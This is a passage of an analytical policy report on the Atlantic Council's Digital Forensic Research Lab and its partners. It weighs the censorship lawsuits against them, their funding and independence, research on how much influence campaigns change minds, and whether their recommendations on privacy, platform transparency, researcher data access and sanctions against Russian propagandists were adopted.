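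Stamos was less convincing about the Virality Project, the partners' follow-up work on Covid-19 vaccines. The journalist Matt Taibbi had published part of an email that seemed to recommend action even against true stories of vaccine side effects. Stamos replied that students had only been asking companies which kinds of story they wanted to hear about. His reply explains the email's purpose, but it also implies that the project was offering to report true stories.

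The House Judiciary Committee has published the partnership's ticket data, which could resolve much of this dispute. An independent reviewer could match each flag to its post, check whether the post was true and lawful, and record who reported it and what the platform did. The results would support the critics if platforms regularly removed accurate posts after government tips, and the partners if platforms often refused to act and removed only impostors and threats.

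### What the courts decided

One lawsuit named both the Atlantic Council and Brookie. Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against vaccine and mask mandates, and Jim Hoft, owner of the website The Gateway Pundit, filed it in May 2023. FindLaw's *Hines v. Stamos* lists five claims, including a civil rights conspiracy and a breach of the First Amendment. The plaintiffs sought damages on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The early disputes were procedural, and in 2024 an appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge, Terry Doughty, had ruled on arbitration before deciding whether he had jurisdiction over the defendants.

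By then the Supreme Court had decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and several social media users, including Hines and Hoft, had sued federal officials. Doughty had granted an injunction in that case on 4 July 2023, writing that the allegations, if true, described "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out what remained of the injunction. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek one because none had shown that the officials were likely to harm them in the future. The Court therefore did not rule on whether officials had unlawfully coerced the platforms.

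In December 2024 Doughty let Hines and Hoft gather evidence about the defendants' connections to Louisiana. Their lawyers celebrated the ruling in America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council, and Aspen*, confident that the documents would prove censorship. On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the whole case for lack of standing and jurisdiction. Renée DiResta, a defendant and former research manager of the Stanford centre, quoted his opinion that week in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). According to her post, Doughty agreed that "discovery has confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the projects had coerced a platform to censor the plaintiffs.

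The evidence about Hines was especially thin. Her content appeared in one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. The Gateway Pundit appeared in 19 tickets, and the partnership had passed some of those to platforms. In one case, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the flag arrived. Hoft accepted the dismissal, but Hines appealed, and the appeals court affirmed it on 24 November 2026 (DiResta, 2026, *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*).

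DiResta is not neutral, but the judge she quotes had been the critics' most sympathetic listener. His finding is strong evidence against the claim that the partnership coerced platforms into silencing these two plaintiffs. It does not cover every user whose post the partnership flagged, and it does not settle whether a private group with close government contacts should do such work at all.

The Council also had to deal with a lawsuit to which it was not a party. The voting technology company Smartmatic had sued the television network One America News for defamation, and OAN (2024) asked a court to make the Council hand over documents, or at least those it had already given to the House Judiciary Committee. Pressure of this kind can stop research however the courts rule. Stanford closed its Internet Observatory in June 2024 after spending, by DiResta's account, millions on its defence, and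 the partnership did not operate in that year's election.

### Funding and independence

The Atlantic Council's funding could give its witnesses a conflict of interest even if they are honest about censorship. Shellenberger lists the Defense Department, three armed services, the State Department and the US aid agency among the council's funders, along with energy companies and weapons manufacturers. An organisation with these donors might have reason to exaggerate foreign threats or to go easy on the US government.

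The lab's entry in the partnership's report describes it as "part of and funded by the Atlantic Council" and refers readers to the Council's list of donors, which covers the Council as a whole. Neither document identifies a federal grant to DFRLab, from the GEC or any other agency. The GEC's tickets show contact with the partnership but are not evidence of funding, so a GEC grant to the lab is unproven. Federal award records, including those for grants passed on by other recipients, would show whether one existed, and the grant agreements would show whether officials could choose the lab's subjects or change its findings.

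Both sides have made careless claims about the partnership's funding. Shellenberger called all four partners government-funded, though he listed only private donors as Stanford's original backers. Stamos told the committee that the 2020 project had received no public funding, but according to the project's final report, some University of Washington researchers had partial support from the National Science Foundation and a federal health institute.

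House disclosure rules would reveal only some of this. A non-government witness must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject. The rule covers roughly the previous three years and includes money paid to the organisation the witness represents. Witnesses need not list corporate donors. The rule had little bearing on DFRLab's evidence, since only Kalenský testified to the House, and he represented another part of the Council.

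Disclosure can reveal a possible conflict, but not whether money changed anyone's conclusions. Jackson attacked Facebook's business model three years after the Council became the company's partner, which is some evidence of independence from Facebook. A broader test would compare how often and how critically the lab investigates campaigns by the Council's government and corporate funders with its treatment of Russia and China.

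### Whether influence campaigns change minds

DFRLab's witnesses treated foreign campaigns as a serious danger, though Kalenský had no measurements of their effect. Shellenberger argued that Russia's posts and leaked emails had no demonstrable effect on the 2016 US election. He cited Robert Faris, Hal Roberts and Yochai Benkler of Harvard, who had analysed millions of news articles and concluded that right-wing American media were mainly responsible for starting and spreading false stories. The hacked Democratic emails, which were supposed to distract attention from the *Access Hollywood* tape of Trump, generated between 150 and 400 stories a day, compared with two to three thousand about the tape.

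Those numbers measure attention rather than belief. A team led by Gregory Eady and Joshua Tucker came closer to measuring belief in 2023, when it compared what a panel of American Twitter users had seen in 2016 with how their survey answers changed. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian troll accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. This is good evidence that the troll campaign had little effect on Twitter users, but the study didn't test the effects of the hacked emails or of campaigns in smaller countries.

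Jankowicz warned in 2025 that the United States was more exposed to foreign campaigns than a decade earlier. She cited a pro-Russian network of more than 1,100 accounts that had produced over 100 million posts. Those figures measure the network's output, which is a poor guide to its influence. For example, DFRLab judged in April 2026 that Spamouflage's campaign against the Tibetan exile elections had limited reach. The lab deserves credit for reporting this, since a more alarming finding would have drawn more attention. Even limited reach could matter in so small an electorate, however, if the campaign persuaded or frightened a few hundred voters.

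The partnership had a stronger case about domestic falsehoods. Its report argued that the story of a stolen election had driven the attack on the Capitol, and many of the people who spread that story, including the president, had enormous audiences. It is less clear whether flagging posts helped. The same report found that fact-checks had mixed results and that removals and labels sometimes reinforced the belief that platforms were hiding the truth.

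Platforms could answer much of this by withholding labels from a random sample of users and comparing what the two groups came to believe. For foreign campaigns, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a vote and match their answers to records, held only by the companies, of which posts each person saw.

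## What became of the recommendations

Many groups asked for the same laws as DFRLab, and officials rarely say whose advice they followed, so the adoption of a recommendation is by itself weak evidence of the lab's influence. The evidence is strongest when an official text names DFRLab as a source for a measure. It is weaker when the text doesn't name the lab but adopts a proposal distinctive enough to suggest it came from there, and weakest when policy only changed in the direction the lab recommended.

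No law or policy on Jackson's list is known to cite the lab or to match a proposal unique to it. A few resembled the lab's proposals, but most of those had begun before she spoke.

### Jackson's list

| Jackson's request | Already under way in December 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law | Years of earlier bills | Latest bill in a House committee | No uptake |
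| FTC privacy bureau | Part of the House's Build Back Better bill | No bureau | No uptake |
| Transparency law | Several bills | Main bill in a Senate committee | Parallel in the EU only |
| One White House technology lead | No known plan | No known post | No uptake |
| Larger place for technology in diplomacy | State Department bureau announced | Bureau opened, later lost standing | Parallel |
| Honest Ads Act | First introduced in 2017 | Never passed; narrower election rule in force | Partial parallel |
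| Social Media DATA Act | Introduced in May 2021 | Lapsed in January 2023 | No uptake |
| FTC Technologists Act | Introduced in 2021 | Lapsed; FTC opened a similar office itself | Parallel |

Congress came closest to passing a privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached a floor vote, according to Legis1. Quinlan (2026) writes in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that the bill failed to leave committee, but the committee's vote contradicts this. A second bipartisan attempt failed in 2024. A privacy lawyer told Quinlan that some of these efforts failed because lawmakers from California and other states would not let a federal law override their states' laws.

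That dispute complicates Jackson's first recommendation. She wanted everyone to have protections like those in California's and Illinois's privacy laws, but the 2024 bill would have displaced Illinois's law on biometric data. A comprehensive federal law could therefore have left some Americans with less protection than they already had.

The current bill, the SECURE Data Act, has the same problem and less support. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists eleven Republican sponsors, no Democrats and no formal action since the bill went to committee in April 2026. At a hearing in June, Republicans wanted one national standard and Democrats wanted to keep stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) names four witnesses, who came from a software trade group, a chamber of commerce, a privacy organisation and a law firm. None came from DFRLab.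 Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". House negotiators announced a narrower deal on children's online safety in June, which included provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

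Congress has addressed one part of Jackson's complaint. In April 2024 it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts bulk transfers to a slightly longer list of countries. These measures partly close what she had called a backdoor for foreign governments, but they leave the domestic trade in personal data alone. The overlap with her testimony is not evidence of her influence, since many people in Washington had been warning about Chinese access to American data.

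Little of the list was new. The House, for example, had already approved the FTC bureau on 19 November 2021, twenty days before the hearing, when it passed the Build Back Better bill by 220 votes to 213. The bill provided $500 million for privacy and data security enforcement, including a dedicated bureau, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *Biden's Build Back Better Act Aims to Strengthen the FTC's Privacy* (2021). Jackson was asking senators to keep that provision. The Senate never passed the bill. *August 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Kankirawatana, 2022) reported that the slimmer Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 left out the extra FTC money and powers. The FTC began work on its own privacy rules that month, while warning that its legal authority might fall short. It had issued no general rule by the time its leadership changed in 2025.

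The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated December, shows no privacy bureau, and the agency is unlikely to add one. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told House appropriators in May 2025 that he wanted to cut staff by about 15 percent, to around 1,100. Jackson had cited a staff of almost exactly that size as evidence that the agency was too small.

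Ben Ray Luján, who chaired Jackson's hearing, had introduced the FTC Technologists Act five weeks earlier to create an office of technical experts at the FTC. The Lobby News' *Federal Trade Commission Technologists Act of 2021* (2021) records no action after the bill's referral to committee, and LegiScan's *Federal Trade Commission Technologists Act of 2021* (2021) lists the House version as dead in committee. The FTC nonetheless opened an Office of Technology with dedicated staff in February 2023, on its own authority. The office still existed in December 2025, under an acting head, but a future chairman could close it because no statute requires it.

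The two advertising bills have not become law, but a Federal Election Commission rule has required disclaimers on paid political advertising online since March 2023. The rule does not require large platforms to keep a public archive of political advertisements, as the Honest Ads Act would have.

Jackson wanted one White House official to have authority across the National Security Council, the National Economic Council, the Domestic Policy Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Neither Biden nor Trump is known to have created that post. Trump's appointment of David Sacks to oversee AI and cryptocurrency was the closest match, but the job covered only part of the field.

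Later events matched the recommendations most closely in diplomacy. In her testimony, Jackson welcomed the technology bureau that the State Department had announced in October 2021 and asked Congress to give it money and authority. The bureau opened in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. She had also mentioned the contest to lead the UN telecommunications agency, which the American candidate won. In 2025, however, a reorganisation moved the bureau from the deputy secretary's oversight to the department's economic branch. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the department had told American diplomats to lobby European governments against the Digital Services Act, which Jackson had urged Congress to build on.

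### Researcher data access

Independent researchers often learn how a platform works only through leaks. Dean Jackson, the former January 6 committee analyst, told Hendrix about a report leaked by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. It found that the "Stop the Steal" groups had grown mainly through invitations rather than recommendations, and that 0.3 percent of members had sent 30 percent of the invitations. Rules about recommender algorithms would have done little to slow that growth, and an outsider working from public posts would have struggled to discover how it happened.

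Rose Jackson told the Senate that data access could be improved through legislation and through a coalition that DFRLab was starting with several other organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The coalition's members would agree on what transparency meant and spell out the trade-offs, so that lawmakers in different countries would at least use the same definitions. She expected "a great deal of progress" within a year. She did not name the coalition or set out its proposals, so its influence is hard to trace. No law on data access is known to cite it.

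The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, a year before the hearing. The proposal included a right for vetted researchers to access platform data. Jackson predicted that the Act would pass within a year, and it came into force in November 2022. Its strictest duties, for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, began to apply in August 2023.

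The DSA gives researchers two routes to data. For public data, such as posts and view counts, they can ask the company directly, and it must let qualified researchers use the data to study risks to society. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. The regulator then sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. This second route opened only in October 2025, after the Commission wrote the detailed rules.

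Much of this resembles Jackson's written advice to Senator Sinema, which was to let a regulator settle the details and admit only qualified non-profit researchers who publish their work. But the Commission's 2020 proposal, which came before that advice, already required researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to have a proven record of expertise, so Jackson was more likely borrowing from Europe than shaping its law. During the negotiations, European lawmakers extended access beyond universities, which suited groups like DFRLab, but many organisations had asked for that. Neither the DSA nor the detailed rules name the lab or the coalition. Any wording the lab proposed for those rules would most likely appear in the Commission's 2023 and 2024 consultations on them.

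Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million over its obstruction of researchers, its advertising archive and its paid verification badges. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

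Researchers have also had difficulty using the new legal right to data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated systems, reported that slow regulators and resistance from platforms had stalled its requests. It wanted regulators to act against companies that did not comply. The October issue of *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from EU DisinfoLab, summarises this account. EU DisinfoLab is a Brussels group unconnected with DFRLab. The legal right is an advance on the American position, but so far it has given AlgorithmWatch little data.

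The September 2026 issue of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* reported that the Commission had designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA. This lets researchers use the law to ask OpenAI for data on risks from ChatGPT's answers. DFRLab has so far studied these risks from outside the company, through its work on the Pravda network.

In the United States, the main proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA). Senators Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Rob Portman announced it the same day Jackson testified, according to techyes' *New social media transparency bill would force Facebook to open up* (2021), so her testimony cannot have inspired it. The lab could have advised the drafters earlier, but no known document shows that it did.

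Perrino (2023), in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, traces the bill from that draft to its introduction in 2022 and reintroduction in June 2023. Coons introduced it again on 1 December 2025 with Bill Cassidy, a Republican. Under this version, researchers would submit projects to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to support the approved ones under strict privacy rules. Platforms would also have to publish an archive of advertisements, data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms. The bill would legally protect researchers who automatically collect public posts, provided they follow privacy safeguards. This addresses Jackson's complaint about terms of service that forbid research.

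Senator Chris Coons' office announced the bill in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), which lists nine endorsing organisations. DFRLab and the Atlantic Council are not among them. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) listed no further action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

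The technology trade group NetChoice objects that PATA would make personal data less secure, since hackers can attack even well-meaning researchers. It warned of "dozens of Cambridge Analytica-style data breaches", a reference to the political consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook profiles through an academic's app. The comparison is a fair warning about weak vetting, but PATA would require federal agencies to approve projects and set security rules, which nobody did in that case. The choice of agency may now be the larger problem, because the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research in April 2025, and scholars in DFRLab's field might doubt that it would approve their projects.

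Platforms have reduced the data access they voluntarily give researchers. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts. In some respects, American researchers now have less access than they did when Jackson complained to the Senate that they had too little.

### Holt's statement and Kalenský's sanctions

It is unconfirmed whether the January 6 committee used Jared Holt's statement. Just Security's *Introduction to Expert Statements on Role of Extremism* lists it among the submissions and notes that the committee used only some of them in its final report, without identifying which. The report's endnotes would settle the question. Any citation there would be to the lab's research and not to a policy proposal, since Holt made none. He mainly asked for an account that gave due weight to the wider movement,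 but the committee chose to concentrate on Trump.

Kalenský's recommendations fared much better, especially in Europe. Around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU sanctioned several leading Russian propagandists, including Margarita Simonyan, the editor-in-chief of RT. In March it banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting, a harsher step than refusing press accreditation, which he had suggested. In May the United States sanctioned three Russian state television channels, which stopped American companies from advertising on them, as he had asked in 2019.

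These measures closely match his recommendations, but the match does not show that his testimony led to them. The EU had already sanctioned one propagandist before he testified, and others had called for more sanctions. The invasion explains the timing far better than a House hearing three years earlier. Facebook and Twitter also adopted something like the warning labels he wanted when they began marking state-controlled outlets in 2020, but Twitter dropped its labels in 2023.

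### The closures in Washington

Since late 2024 the US government has closed most of the offices that would have carried out the first half of Kalenský's programme, documenting foreign campaigns and warning the public. The first to close was the Global Engagement Center, whose legal authority expired on 23 December 2024 after Congress dropped an extension from a spending bill. Republicans had accused it of helping to censor Americans, and its defenders replied that it worked only on foreign propaganda. The State Department moved some of the staff to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed on 16 April 2025. Rubio said the Global Engagement Center had cost more than $50 million a year and had tried to silence the Americans it was supposed to serve.

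Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017 after Russia interfered in the previous year's election, on 5 February 2025. In a memo, she said the closure would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers. The memo also limited criminal charges for unregistered foreign agents to conduct resembling traditional espionage. That month the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, which had worked with the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020, put staff who handled election disinformation on leave. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, calling it redundant.

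In an article excerpted in beSpacific's *In the fight against foreign information manipulation*, the Atlantic Council argued that closing programmes such as the FBI task force left "a dangerous vacuum" in national defence. It said the government should treat foreign information manipulation as an act of hybrid war, meaning hostile action short of open fighting. It drew on the administration's own 2025 threat assessment, which described Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns to divide Americans. Its examples included fake news sites for veterans that Iran sponsored before the 2024 election, and Iranian hackers' break-ins to email accounts associated with Trump's campaign.

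The Council had a good point about the threat assessment, because the government was closing its defences while its own intelligence agencies reported continuing attacks. The examples are less useful for judging what the country lost, because they show that foreign states were trying, but not how many campaigns the closed offices had stopped or whether other agencies could do the same work. The FBI, for instance, can still investigate the hacking of email accounts as an ordinary crime, without a special task force.

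Shellenberger, one of the critics, asked Congress in 2023 to stop funding the researchers, and by 2025 the government was closing offices and cancelling grants. As with the lab's recommendations, this doesn't prove that his request caused the change, because many Republicans were making similar demands. Even so, federal policy had moved much closer to his recommendations than to Jackson's.

### Work in Europe

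DFRLab has recently aimed much of its policy advice at the European Union. Its *Latest Publications* (2026) includes two papers on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Mark Scott, a former technology journalist, wrote both, one of them with Richard Woods. The first, published in April, considered how the budget could support democratic resilience. The second, published in September, argued that the EU's plan for digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, lacks a funded and independent body to hold the EU's own technology investments to account. Scott also wrote an August paper on the loss of trust between Europe and the United States over digital rules.

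The lab also publishes investigations that European officials could use. In 2026 it reported on Russian-linked campaigns targeting the Baltic states, Bulgaria's elections and support for sanctions in Estonia. The Atlantic Council also has access to policymakers. Its *Transatlantic digital relations* (2026) describes a September event where senior European and American officials and experts discussed sovereignty, security and competitiveness.

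None of these recommendations has a documented result so far. No EU law or budget text is known to cite the papers, and the budget they address does not begin until 2028. The September proposal for an independent body to scrutinise the EU's technology spending is at least specific enough to check against the final budget. Funding for such a body would count as a match if the Commission had not already planned one.
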